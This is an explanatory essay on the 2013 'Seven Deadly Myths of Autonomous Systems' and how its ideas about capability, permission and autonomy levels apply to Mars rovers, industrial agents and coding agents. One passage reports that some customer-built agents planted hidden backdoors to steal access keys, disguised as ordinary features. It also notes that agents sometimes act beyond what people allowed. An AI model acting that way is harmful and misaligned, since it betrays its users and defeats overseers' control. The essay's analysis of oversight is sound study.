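# The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems: the 2013 argument and how it has held up

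## What the 2013 article claimed and why it was written

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it carries out a task without a person steering each step, such as a drone that flies between set points, a spacecraft that repairs its own plan, or a car that drives itself. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* is a short essay on what engineers and their sponsors get wrong about such machines. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods published it in the May–June 2013 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, in a regular column on human-centered computing that Hoffman and Bradshaw edited with Ken Ford. The four argued that designers wrongly treat autonomy as something they can add to a machine, one level at a time, until it no longer needs people.

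Bradshaw, Hoffman and Johnson worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and Woods was a professor at Ohio State University. The essay belongs to cognitive systems engineering, a field that studies people and machines as one working unit. The University of St Andrews, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, names Woods and Erik Hollnagel as the field's originators. Their paper *Cognitive systems engineering*, published in 1983 and reprinted in 1999, contrasts their approach with older studies of people and machines, which had dealt mainly with physical and physiological matters. After a plane crash, someone trained in this field will ask how the pilot and the autopilot came to work against each other, and will distrust any finding that one of them simply failed.

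### The seven myths

Bradshaw and colleagues state each myth as a belief that the reader should give up. In order, and close to their wording, the beliefs are:

1. Autonomy is one single quantity.
2. "Levels of autonomy" give a useful scientific basis for planning how to develop autonomous systems.
3. Autonomy is a widget, a separate component of a machine.
4. Autonomous systems are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy, once achieved, removes the need for people and machines to collaborate.
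6. As machines gain autonomy, they work as simple substitutes for human ability, or as multipliers of it.
7. Full autonomy is possible, and it is always desirable.

The fourth myth looks like a tautology, so calling it false seems contradictory. The article argues that no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation, so the word "autonomous" alone always leaves out the conditions under which it applies. The seventh myth combines two claims, either of which could be false while the other is true. It also relies on the phrase "full autonomy", which may mean competence in every circumstance, doing one bounded task with no human help, or complete freedom from human authority. A driverless taxi that handles every trip within one city would be fully autonomous only in the second sense.

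The title alludes to the seven deadly sins. The authors explain that those sins got their name partly because committing one leads to further wrongdoing, and they think false beliefs about autonomy lead to one another in the same way. Some of these links are nearly logical. Anyone who thinks autonomy is a single quantity will look for a scale to measure it on, but that scale has nothing to rank if no such quantity exists. Other links are claims about how people in institutions behave. Sponsors who expect full autonomy to end the need for collaboration begin to assume that "all we need is more autonomy", and then that they can leave out human factors, the study of how people use equipment. Engineers who expect a machine to substitute directly for a person produce "clumsy automation", which burdens its users, and then try to relieve that burden by automating more.

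These stories are plausible, but the article includes no survey of designers and does not trace any procurement program from one false belief to the next. Belief in the second myth is the best documented, because a government task force had just met many people who held it.

### The Defense Science Board report

The Defense Science Board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. In March 2010 the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition asked it to form a task force on autonomy. The request, which appears as an appendix to the board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), referred to "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy." The under secretary wanted more aggressive uses of autonomy, an account of the barriers (including "failures of imagination" and habits carried over from crewed vehicles), and a roadmap for realizing the battlefield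 potential of autonomous systems as quickly and efficiently as possible. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory chaired the task force. Its ten other members included university researchers, two retired generals, a retired admiral, and employees of Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems.

The co-chairs concluded that the armed services were using too little autonomy. They wrote that automatic take-off and landing, navigation between waypoints, path planning and automatic return to base after a lost radio link were proven but underused. They blamed poor design, research that the services did not coordinate, and a wartime rush that sent unmanned vehicles to the front before anyone had worked out how to use them or trained the crews. They also blamed fear among some military leaders, who associated the word "autonomy" with computers taking uncontrolled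 action. When the report came out, the Federation of American Scientists gave its summary the fair title *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

Bradshaw and colleagues quote the task force's most critical remarks: its members advise the Pentagon to abandon the debate over levels of autonomy, object to treating autonomy as a widget, and say that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. The quotations are accurate, but they come from an argument for using more autonomy and designing it better, which a reader of the 2013 essay alone could easily miss. Bradshaw and colleagues are also less hostile to autonomy than their title suggests, since they call further research on more capable machines essential.

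The two documents differ on staffing. The Defense Science Board task force had seen the effects of bad design, and reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol of unmanned aircraft. It still expected well-designed autonomy to let the services do the same work with fewer people, and saw this as a possibly important benefit when budgets were about to shrink. "The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" warns that more autonomy demands different human expertise and "not always fewer humans". This allows for savings in some cases but emphasizes that they are not guaranteed.

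David Woods, who co-wrote "The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems", also sat on the task force, which the essay does not mention. The essay reports that the "retired flag officers, technologists, and academics" on the task force found the definitions of levels irrelevant "overwhelmingly and unanimously", and it ends by commending the board's work. Woods's influence shows in the task force's report, which calls autonomous systems "joint human-machine cognitive systems", the vocabulary of his field, and cites his books. It also analyzes designs through five trade-offs, a year after Hoffman and Woods had published a paper on five fundamental trade-offs in systems of people and machines. The board's agreement with the essay therefore should not count as independent confirmation. It is still some evidence, because the former commanders and the defense contractors' employees on the task force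 had no stake in Woods's theories, and the contractors had some reason to like the idea of autonomy as a product.

### Automation, autonomy and agents

Automation means giving a machine work that a person would otherwise do. Engineers tend to use the word "autonomy" for its more advanced forms, as Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw remark in *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (2014). The two have no sharp line between them, and the Defense Science Board task force did not try to draw one. It called autonomy a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. For its own purposes, it counted as autonomous any capability that people delegate to a machine. That includes the spinning-ball governor on an old steam engine, which the task force gave as the first device to which engineers applied the term.

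A work system consists of the people and machines doing a job, along with the task and the setting. Most of the article's claims are about work systems, even when they seem to be about a machine.

The remaining terms come from a later technology, the AI agent. An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it act toward a goal over many steps. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and memory and sets the permissions and the rules for stopping. A harness might let a programming agent edit files freely but require a person's approval before it deletes one. How much an agent may do alone therefore depends partly on the harness, and someone could change that limit in a minute without changing the model. The work system includes the agent and its harness, along with the person who set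 the task, the colleagues who will review the result, and the code the agent is changing.

### Where the ideas came from

Little in the essay was new in 2013, and the essay did not claim otherwise. Its oldest theme goes back at least thirty years, to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London whom the essay does not cite. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) looked at the control rooms of industrial plants, where designers tried to remove unreliable operators by automating whatever they could. The operator was left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and had to monitor the machine as well. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Skill at manual control also fades without practice,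 yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman agreed that automation had these problems but disagreed about their cause. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot silently corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, Norman (1989) asked the reader to imagine a first officer flying the same plane by hand. Long before reaching the limit, that officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. Norman concluded that the crew had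 lacked feedback. He thought the automation of his day was at the worst possible level of intelligence, because it could take control but couldn't report on what it was doing. He proposed making it either less intelligent or more so. The second option matters for any later reading of the myths, because a machine that kept its crew informed as well as a good first officer does would answer his objection.

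Woods came to the subject through cockpit research with Nadine Sarter. Their 1997 chapter with Charles Billings described "automation surprises", and *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) explains the idea. The crew expects the automation to do something other than what it is set to do, and typically discovers the mismatch from the aircraft's behavior, for instance when it flies straight through the altitude at which it should have leveled off. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, when the crew's understanding of it is incomplete, and when it gives weak feedback. This research draws on simulator sessions, surveys of pilots and incident reports, which makes it the strongest evidence in the earlier work behind the essay. It also found that most of these breakdowns had no significant consequences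 because skilled crews caught them in time, a caution that the essay largely omits.

The research then moved from displays to teamwork. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that people working with a machine should be able to see what it is doing and will do next (observability) and redirect it when they see a need (directability). Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, added that teammates must be able to predict one another, and that each must in effect agree to work toward the shared goal and to warn the others before dropping out. They believed that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into such an agreement. Three of the paper's five authors, Woods, Bradshaw and Hoffman, went on to co-write the 2013 essay, which inherited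 this forecast about technology.

### What kind of argument it is

Bradshaw and colleagues collected no data for the essay. They reason from the meanings of words, from cases that others had described (NASA's Mars rovers, a US Navy program to shrink ships' crews), and from earlier research, much of it their own. At least 13 of the 22 works they cite have one of the four as an author. Their most compact evidence is a table that compares eight promised benefits of automation with what users actually experienced. They took it from the 1997 chapter on automation surprises and call the second column "empirical results", though it contains general statements and no measurements. They also choose cases that illustrate their points and spend little time on those that might not. For example, they acknowledge in only one sentence that keeping people out makes sense for some jobs in industrial manufacturing.

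An opinion column in a technical magazine can legitimately argue a position, but the essay's claims need to be tested in different ways. The claim that no machine is competent in every possible situation is true almost by definition, so later inventions are unlikely to refute it. The prediction that machines will stay limited in the generality of their reasoning "for the foreseeable future" can be compared with what happened in the following years. The claim that "levels" mislead designers can be checked against how designers have used them in practice.

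Two more articles followed in the same magazine in 2014. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw applied the myths to the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which had shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Seven Cardinal Virtues of Human-Machine Teamwork*, Johnson, Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Paul Feltovich provided the constructive half promised in the first essay, a set of design principles drawn from a robotics competition.

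## Two meanings of autonomy: what a machine can do and what it is allowed to do

The first myth is that autonomy is a single thing that everyone understands. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that the word has two everyday senses. One is self-sufficiency, the ability of a person or machine to take care of itself. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for someone who can live independently. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region within a country. For a machine, self-sufficiency is how far it can do a given task without help, and self-directedness is how far it does so without outside control.

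A machine can have the ability to act on its own without the permission, or the reverse, and so can a person or a region. A region may govern itself but depend on the national treasury for most of its budget, while a prisoner may be capable of living alone but not allowed to. A robot lawnmower left running unattended is free to go anywhere in the garden, but it may drive into the pond if it cannot detect water. An airliner's autopilot may be able to land in fog, but it does not land the plane when the captain decides to fly the approach by hand. Whether the mower or the autopilot is more autonomous depends on which meaning is used.

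This part of the argument against the first myth is a matter of definition. If what a machine can do and what it is allowed to do nearly always increased and decreased together in practice, engineers could treat them as one quantity and lose little. The practical importance of the distinction therefore depends on how often the two diverge and how serious the consequences are.

### The diagram

Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two properties on a square, with self-sufficiency increasing from left to right and self-directedness from bottom to top. They label each corner with a problem.

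The bottom left corner is burden, where the machine can do little and is allowed to do little, so its operators do nearly all the work. For example, the driver of a bomb-disposal robot may steer every movement of its arm. The top left corner is over-trust, where people let a machine act freely in a situation that exceeds its abilities, as with the lawnmower. The bottom right corner is under-reliance, where the machine could do the job but custom or policy prevents it, as with the idle autopilot.

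Bradshaw and colleagues label the top right corner, where a machine is high on both properties, "not well understood". A machine there is competent and free to act on its own, but the people who work with it cannot tell what it is doing or will do next. Woods calls this "strong silent automation", and the autopilot in Norman's China Airlines example comes close to it.

"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" nevertheless tells designers to move diagonally from burden, where a machine has little capability or freedom, toward the top right, where it has a lot of both. Most engineers who make a machine more capable want to reduce its operators' work. Extra capability alone does not do this, because operators who still approve every step have as much work as before. Extra freedom alone reduces their work only until the machine meets something it cannot handle. Designers therefore have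 to increase both together, and near the top right they also have to keep the machine observable, predictable and directable.

The balance between the two properties also shifts with circumstances. A car that drives itself well on a dry road moves to the left of the square when snow covers the lane markings, and the freedom that suited it an hour earlier is now too much. Bradshaw and colleagues insist that a person must always be the one to notice and adjust, since only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine and answer for the consequences.

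Over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less, so both are mistakes by definition. Placing a particular machine on the two axes is harder, because neither axis has a unit. The "45-degree diagonal" is therefore a figure of speech, and two engineers could put the same robot in different corners without either being able to prove the other wrong.

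Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, offer a unit for something close to the horizontal axis. They consider every course of events that a robot's program could produce, from any starting state, before a deadline. This set is the robot's behavior potential, BP. Some of those courses reach a goal state in time, and they make up its success potential, SP. The robot's "fulfillment" is the ratio of the two:

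Fulfillment = |SP| / |BP|

The bars stand for the size of each set. A robot with a score of 1 always succeeds, and the lower the score, the more help it needs. The paper's running example is a thermostat that controls an air conditioner and has 20 minutes to cool a room to a chosen temperature or below. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, the thermostat succeeds from every starting temperature and scores 1. It would outscore a self-driving car that handles thousands of situations and fails in a few. Goodrich and colleagues accept this result and explain that the thermostat needs no human input but has a very small behavior potential. Self-sufficiency therefore includes at least two quantities: how reliably a machine does its job and how much it can do.

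### The Mars rovers

Bradshaw and colleagues cite NASA's early Mars rovers as a real case of under-reliance. Failure would have been extremely expensive, so NASA did not fully trust the rovers' abilities and had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them.

The rovers' own engineers partly support this. Spirit and Opportunity landed in 2004, and *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) explains that operators could command each motion directly or delegate parts of the job. The rover could choose its own motions, measure how far it had actually moved, interpret the terrain and even select targets of interest, though this last mode remained "largely underused". Opportunity covered 2.4 kilometers under its own navigation in 14 years, according to *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, out of a total of about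 45. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that Curiosity, which landed in 2012, did about 6.2 percent of its traveling autonomously.

Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, has reversed the proportion. In October 2026 it passed Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world, and collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that the rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, handled more than 90 percent of the distance.

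NASA's greater use of self-driving on Mars seems to reflect better rovers more than greater trust in them. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change partly to a second onboard computer with a co-processor that speeds up image analysis. Perseverance can work out its path while moving, which the older rovers could not. NASA estimates that it crossed one boulder field in about a third of the time other Mars rovers would have needed. When self-driving was slow and driving time each Martian day was limited, planners had good reason to plot drives by hand, even if they trusted the software. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, 2007) describes strategies for choosing between the two kinds of drive, which suggests case-by-case judgment more than general distrust. This weakens the 2013 essay's example.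 The neglect of the target-selection mode may well have been under-reliance, but much of the hand-planned driving was probably a sensible response to what the rovers could do.

Operators can also change how much freedom Perseverance has without changing its abilities, since the rover and its software are the same in every driving mode. In its standard self-driving mode, the rover maps the ground ahead and steers around obstacles. In "guarded" mode, it makes the same assessment but stops at an obstacle and waits. In "unguarded" mode, it follows the path sent from Earth and ignores what its image processing has found.

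These modes make the 90 percent figure harder to interpret. Maimone and colleagues write that Perseverance did over 90 percent of its driving autonomously, but their breakdown by mode, which runs to December 2025, gives the full self-driving mode 75 percent of the distance and the unguarded mode 23 percent. They do not reconcile the 90 percent figure with this breakdown. It may include drives in which the rover analyzed the terrain but did not control the route. If so, it measures the rover's computation more than its decision-making.

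People still choose the destination and sketch a route of waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They also mark "keep-out zones", because AutoNav recognizes large rocks and steep slopes but, according to NASA, does not detect sand. Engineers mostly no longer direct individual wheel movements, but the team is still large. The robotic operations team, which handles the arm and the sampling equipment as well as the driving, has had up to 60 engineers.

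In late 2024 the planners met a case that does not fit the diagram well. The rover measures its progress by comparing successive camera images, a method that had worked 99.83 percent of the time. Near the top of the crater rim it reached 75 meters of ground so featureless that the method failed 34 times, and the failures halted two drives. For the third drive the planners gave the rover more freedom, although a literal reading of the diagram would have them restrict it because its competence had dropped. They disabled the standard protection that stops the rover after such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 meters. They could do this because a mistake would have done little harm. The ground was firm, and the rover was designed to free itself even after 20 meters of driving without forward progress. Bradshaw and colleagues mention the consequences of errors in their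 text, but neither axis of the diagram represents them.

Elsewhere on the rover, NASA has slowly expanded both what the machine can do and what it is allowed to do. Perseverance has software that picks rocks for one of its instruments to examine without asking Earth, similar in spirit to the mode that Spirit and Opportunity's operators neglected. An onboard scheduler also lets it rearrange its day when a task fails or ends early. Operators of earlier rovers had no such tool and drew up constrained schedules from cautious forecasts of power and other resources, as Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain in *In OBP We Trust*. Engineers began work on the scheduler in 2016 and first used it in October 2023. The mission then adopted its more autonomous functions in increments, according to Waldram (2025) in *Rollout of the Simple Planner*.

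The team has been just as careful about letting the rover determine its own position. In February 2026 Perseverance located itself on an orbital map without help, using a commercial processor whose memory has at least 46 unreliable bits. The engineers had isolated the faulty memory, and they let the rover accept a position only if two runs of the calculation agreed to within about 10 centimeters. In this case they made the machine more reliable before letting it act on its own answer.

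In December 2025 the team also let an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, plan routes, a job human planners had done for 28 years. Running on Earth, Claude used orbital images and elevation data to set waypoints for two drives of 210 and 246 meters. It had no authority to send the rover anywhere. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars.

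### Capability and permission in an oil company

AI agents make the distinction easier to apply, because an administrator can read an agent's permissions in its harness. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, proposes that companies give every agent two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. The paper compares an agent to an employee who can do a task alone but must ask for approval first. It does not cite the 2013 essay.

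| Level | What the agent can do | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when someone calls it | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help a person decide | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out multi-step work under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the damage |
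| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting | Make decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

The capability rating sets an upper limit on permission. Within that limit, reviewers choose a level at which the risk is acceptable, considering how much harm the agent could do, whether people could reverse its actions, and who would be accountable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

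Zheng and colleagues apply the method to two systems that their company uses. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Given the instruction "find and fix data gaps", it can diagnose the cause and start a repair job, so they rate its capability at level 4. They run it at level 3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly judged repair could corrupt other data further along. The second system helps engineers interpret some 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3 but is allowed only level 2, where it advises and people act, because an engineer who installs the wrong size of equipment down a well cannot undo the mistake.

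On the square, both systems stand to the right of the diagonal, in the region Bradshaw and colleagues consider an error of under-reliance. Zheng and colleagues call the gap a deliberate choice, not a deficiency. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the two groups measure ability differently. Bradshaw and colleagues mean competence in the situation at hand. An ExxonMobil capability level describes the kind of work an agent can attempt, and an agent may be able to plan a long repair but still get it wrong too often. The developers of the data-repair system limited each component's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because language models become less reliable over longer ones. A level 4 agent with that weakness may have about as much freedom as its competence justifies.

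The paper gives no error rates and does not compare outcomes at different permission levels. Its two cases show that a large company finds the distinction usable, but they do not show that the company has set the levels correctly.

### How much freedom people give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has far more data. The company studied Claude Code, its programming agent, and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. For Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn from when the agent began work until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by a user.

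The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so the researchers concluded that better models could not be the whole explanation and that experienced users were probably coming to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

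Users loosened their control as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks a person to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had completed about ten sessions. They had stopped checking every action in advance and were watching for when to intervene. Claude Code also limited its own freedom by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

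Anthropic infers from these and other figures that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. This is under-reliance on a large scale. Part of the evidence is that, within the company, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The researchers also cite an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

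The case for an overhang is plausible but not well supported. A 45-second turn may be short because the user asked for something small, not because anyone limited the agent. METR's five hours measure how long a person would need, while Anthropic's minutes measure how long the model ran, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for leaving a machine alone with a five-hour job. Automatic approval may have grown because users came to trust the agent too much, and the study did not measure whether experienced users approved the right things. Those users also interrupted more often, which suggests that they were paying attention, but they may have been giving the agent harder work.

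The study covers one company's models, and its most detailed findings come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software, where they can test the result before relying on it. A lawyer or doctor has no equally quick way to check an agent's work. Claude itself rated the tasks' complexity, success and human involvement, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. They found that Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so their estimate that 73 percent of the customers' agent actions had a person in the loop is probably too high.

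### Are two dimensions enough?

Bradshaw and colleagues find it more useful to describe autonomous systems "at least" in terms of two dimensions, which leaves room for others. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed four in 2025, which Anthropic's researchers list as autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The first resembles self-directedness, and the other three mostly divide up what an agent can do. This refinement is reasonable for the same reason that the perfect score of Goodrich's thermostat was misleading. An agent that always succeeds at one simple errand needs different supervision from one that usually succeeds at almost anything, and a single axis for self-sufficiency does not distinguish them.

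A more serious omission is the damage a machine could do, which was the deciding factor for the rover planners and for ExxonMobil. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, include it in a rival diagram for public administration and other regulated work. The horizontal axis is an agent's reach, meaning the information and tools it has. This ranges from answering questions about a supplied text to making payments or changing official records. The vertical axis is how much the agent does without human involvement. They call an agent with great reach whose operator triggers every step a "supertool", and consider it a very good design. They also approve of the "autonomous monitor", such as an agent that continuously scans new legislation but can write only to an internal dashboard. In their view, agents high on both axes face the greatest obstacles, while those low on both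 offer little benefit.

The resulting advice is almost the opposite of the 2013 essay's. Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to raise both properties together. Safin and Balta hold that more of one usually requires less of the other, since an agent working alone has nobody to correct its errors and so should have access to less. Both can be right, because a machine's competence justifies giving it more freedom, while its power to do harm justifies giving it less. An engineer using only the 2013 square might mistake a powerful agent for a competent one. The newer diagram has the opposite weakness, because it treats the model's ability as a separate consideration. Its curves of equally good designs are also only sketched, not based on measurements. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues also score agents on impact and oversight, by inspecting the code that runs them.

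Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a different assumption, that more automation must mean less human control and vice versa. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, cites the 2013 essay with approval, but his two axes are human control and automation. His clearest example is a pump for pain medication. A plain drip has no automation and gives the patient no control. A second design adds automation by using body sensors to choose doses. A third adds control by letting the patient squeeze a trigger for each dose, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses. Shneiderman prefers a fourth, in which the patient squeezes the trigger and the machine works out a safe dose. He grants that some devices, such as airbags, must act too fast for human control, and that people want no automation when they play the piano.

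The fourth pump is hard to place on the 2013 square because it calculates the dose without asking anyone, which sounds self-directed, but the patient decides when to receive it. Self-directedness combines how much a machine does without step-by-step instruction with how far a person can still steer or stop it. Shneiderman separates the two, as did the experienced users of Claude Code when they stopped approving actions and interrupted more. Bradshaw and colleagues do complain about machines that cannot respond to human direction when something goes wrong, but they treat this responsiveness as a further requirement outside their two dimensions. In practice the two diagrams lead to much the same designs. Like the 2013 square, Shneiderman's diagram has no units for its axes, and he calls for research to develop them.

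Another objection is that neither sense of the word captures what autonomy really is. The computer scientist Michael Luck and his colleagues, cited in the 2013 essay, wanted to define an autonomous machine as one that generates its own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues treat this as a belief in autonomy as self-sufficiency, which is odd, because a machine could generate goals and be incapable of achieving any of them. By Luck's standard, Perseverance has very little autonomy, since it steers around boulders on the way to places that people chose. The disagreement is partly about how the word should be used, and NASA's planners can decide whether to let the rover drive itself without resolving it.

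Luck's question becomes more pressing when people ask whether a machine's goals are the right ones, because the 2013 diagram doesn't show this. In Anthropic's study, one group of actions by customers' agents built hidden backdoors for stealing access keys and disguised them as ordinary software features. Claude scored the group 8 out of 10 for autonomy and 6 out of 10 for risk. The researchers believe that many such actions were security tests, but a real attack would occupy the same spot on the diagram as equally competent bug fixing. This problem differs from over-trust, which is a lack of competence that engineers can fix by improving the machine, because improving a machine that pursues the wrong goal makes it more dangerous.

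Bradshaw and colleagues could reply that competence means competence at the task people intended, so a machine with the wrong goal is not competent. That was a natural assumption in 2013, when a thermostat or a rover had only the goals its engineers built in. Designers of language-model agents have to check it. They also have to check the assumption that people alone decide how much freedom a machine has, which is false whenever an agent does more than people have allowed.

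## Levels of autonomy as a guide to building machines

The second myth follows from the belief that autonomy is one quantity. Bradshaw and colleagues describe it as the view that levels of autonomy provide "a useful scientific grounding for the development of autonomous system roadmaps," which are plans that set milestones for the technology over several years. The view they reject is narrow, because a scale of levels could be a bad plan for what to build next and still describe a machine well or help a court decide who should have been watching the road.

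### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale began with undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote vehicles that search under water and recover objects. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of MIT, did not think anyone could yet build a robot to do such work alone. They looked for ways to divide it between an operator and a computer, and arranged the possibilities in ten levels. Seven of them are enough to show the pattern:

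| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job |
| 4 | The computer chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer chooses an action and gives the person time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
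| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone |

The steps measure more than one thing. The person gradually loses control over the action between levels 4 and 7, while from 7 to 8 the computer does no more but reports less. A machine's rank at the top of the scale therefore depends partly on how little it reports to people, and few engineers would choose that as a goal.

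### The Defense Science Board's case

The Defense Science Board task force found that the armed services, and even separate groups within one service, were spending a lot of time and money defining autonomy. Most of their roadmaps seemed to rely on popular versions of Sheridan's scale. The task force gave two reasons why this had been unproductive.

"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" argues that the planners had misread Sheridan. His levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment in a mission. The planners took him to mean that a person hands over a complete task, that a vehicle operates at one level throughout, and that each level is harder to build than the one below. Its other criticism is that they ignored research on how missions work. A mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and people and computers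 may divide each function differently from one minute to the next.

The complaint that people misread Sheridan's levels does not challenge the levels as a description. Bradshaw and colleagues quote the task force's remark that people often misinterpret Sheridan, but they omit the sentence that gives this as the first reason the roadmaps failed. They then criticize the concept of levels itself. The task force recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels, but it also called autonomy "a continuum" from complete human control to high-level supervision, which is a single ordered scale without steps.

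According to the task force, roadmaps based on levels lead to brittle designs. Programmers aiming for a level write the functions it requires and neglect the displays that would let a commander check whether the machine is pursuing the right priorities. The services then need extra people to fill the gaps. This is plausible, but the case against levels includes no example of a program that went wrong in this way.

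The task force wanted designers to examine each system from three angles instead of using levels. They would ask who uses the autonomy, from the operator of a single vehicle up to the mission commander, and how its use changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. They would also look for trade-offs. For example, a planning program might find the best route in expected conditions but perform poorly in unexpected ones. The task force offered this framework only as a starting point for the Pentagon to refine.

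### The seven further objections

Bradshaw and colleagues add seven objections of their own, in about a page. They give few examples, so most of those below are illustrations.

"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" first objects that levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent. A hospital computer at level 5, which acts once a person approves, might label a tumor on a scan, choose a treatment or aim a radiation beam. The level is the same, but the doctor needs different information to approve each action, and the engineers have different problems to solve. This is a strong objection to a single scale, but a weaker one to the revision that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They gave separate levels to four stages of work: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The essay's case against levels does not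 discuss this revision.

Their next objection is that levels are not consistently in order, and airliners provide a good example. An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls. A flight director only displays the steering that the pilot should follow, and an autothrottle sets the engine power. Pilots can switch these on separately. Imagine two crews flying the same type of aircraft, with each function placed roughly on Sheridan and Verplank's scale:

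| Function | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Pilot steers by hand, following the flight director (level 4) | Autopilot steers (level 7) |
| Engine power | Autothrottle sets it (level 7) | Pilot sets it by hand (level 1) |

The first aircraft ranks higher than the second for engine power but lower for steering, and no single level describes either aircraft. Averaging the levels would give 5.5 for the first and 4 for the second, but these averages have no meaning because the steps on the scale have no fixed size.

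Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) quotes a 2013 report on flight decks for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which describes several airlines that ran into this problem. They had started with policies that defined rigid levels of automation. After some experience, they concluded that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", and they let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation. This objection is the most damaging of the seven for a roadmap, because milestones have to come in some order.

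Bradshaw and colleagues also object that autonomy is relative to context, so engineers cannot automate a function well without understanding the task and its goals. A delivery robot might need no supervision in a warehouse closed to people but constant supervision in a hospital corridor. The objection is correct, but it belongs under the essay's fourth myth, and a defender of levels can answer it by stating the conditions along with the level.

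The fourth objection is that levels encourage people to think of simultaneous activity as a sequence. A drone, for example, may hold its course while one operator follows a truck with the camera and another changes the plan. This objection adds little, because the task force had already made this point about concurrent functions.

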